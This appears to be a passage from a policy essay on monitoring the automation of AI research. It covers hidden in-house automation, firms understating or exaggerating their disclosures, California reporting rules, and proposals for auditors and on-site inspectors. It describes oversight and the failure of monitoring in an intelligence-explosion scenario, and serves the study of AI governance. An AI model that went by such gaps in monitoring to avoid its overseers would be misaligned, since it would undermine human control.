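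Even an accurate measure needs a level that triggers action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI has taken over their research, but that neither has said what figure would make it impose limits. Their frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but don't specify how a rise in the share of research that AI leads, say from 26% to 60%, should count towards those thresholds.

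### What could happen out of sight

Outsiders can estimate a company's spending on compute from public sources, count its researchers on LinkedIn, and test the models it releases. But developers use new systems in-house first, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a company could therefore automate much of its research with no visible sign. If progress were accelerating, the company's in-house models would get further ahead of the ones outsiders could test, even if the delay before each release stayed the same.

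Companies have reasons to keep the most useful figures private. A breakdown of compute would help competitors, and a record of major decisions would reveal strategy. Chan and colleagues add that a company might understate how much it had automated because it feared government intervention. But a company that wanted to impress investors might exaggerate, and different ways of counting would make either possible.

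Some laws already require disclosure. California makes large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI used for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. It recommends that companies send governments and independent auditors standard reports on the share of research contributions made by AI and on how quickly software efficiency is improving. It also suggests placing inspectors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

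The same paper asks for data on how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would let economists estimate the returns to research effort much better. Fermi predicted when his pile would go critical because he measured its radiation as each layer went on. Inspectors would have noisier data and a much weaker theory, so they could hardly expect to predict the threshold as exactly, but they might see the feedback getting stronger while there was still time to slow down.
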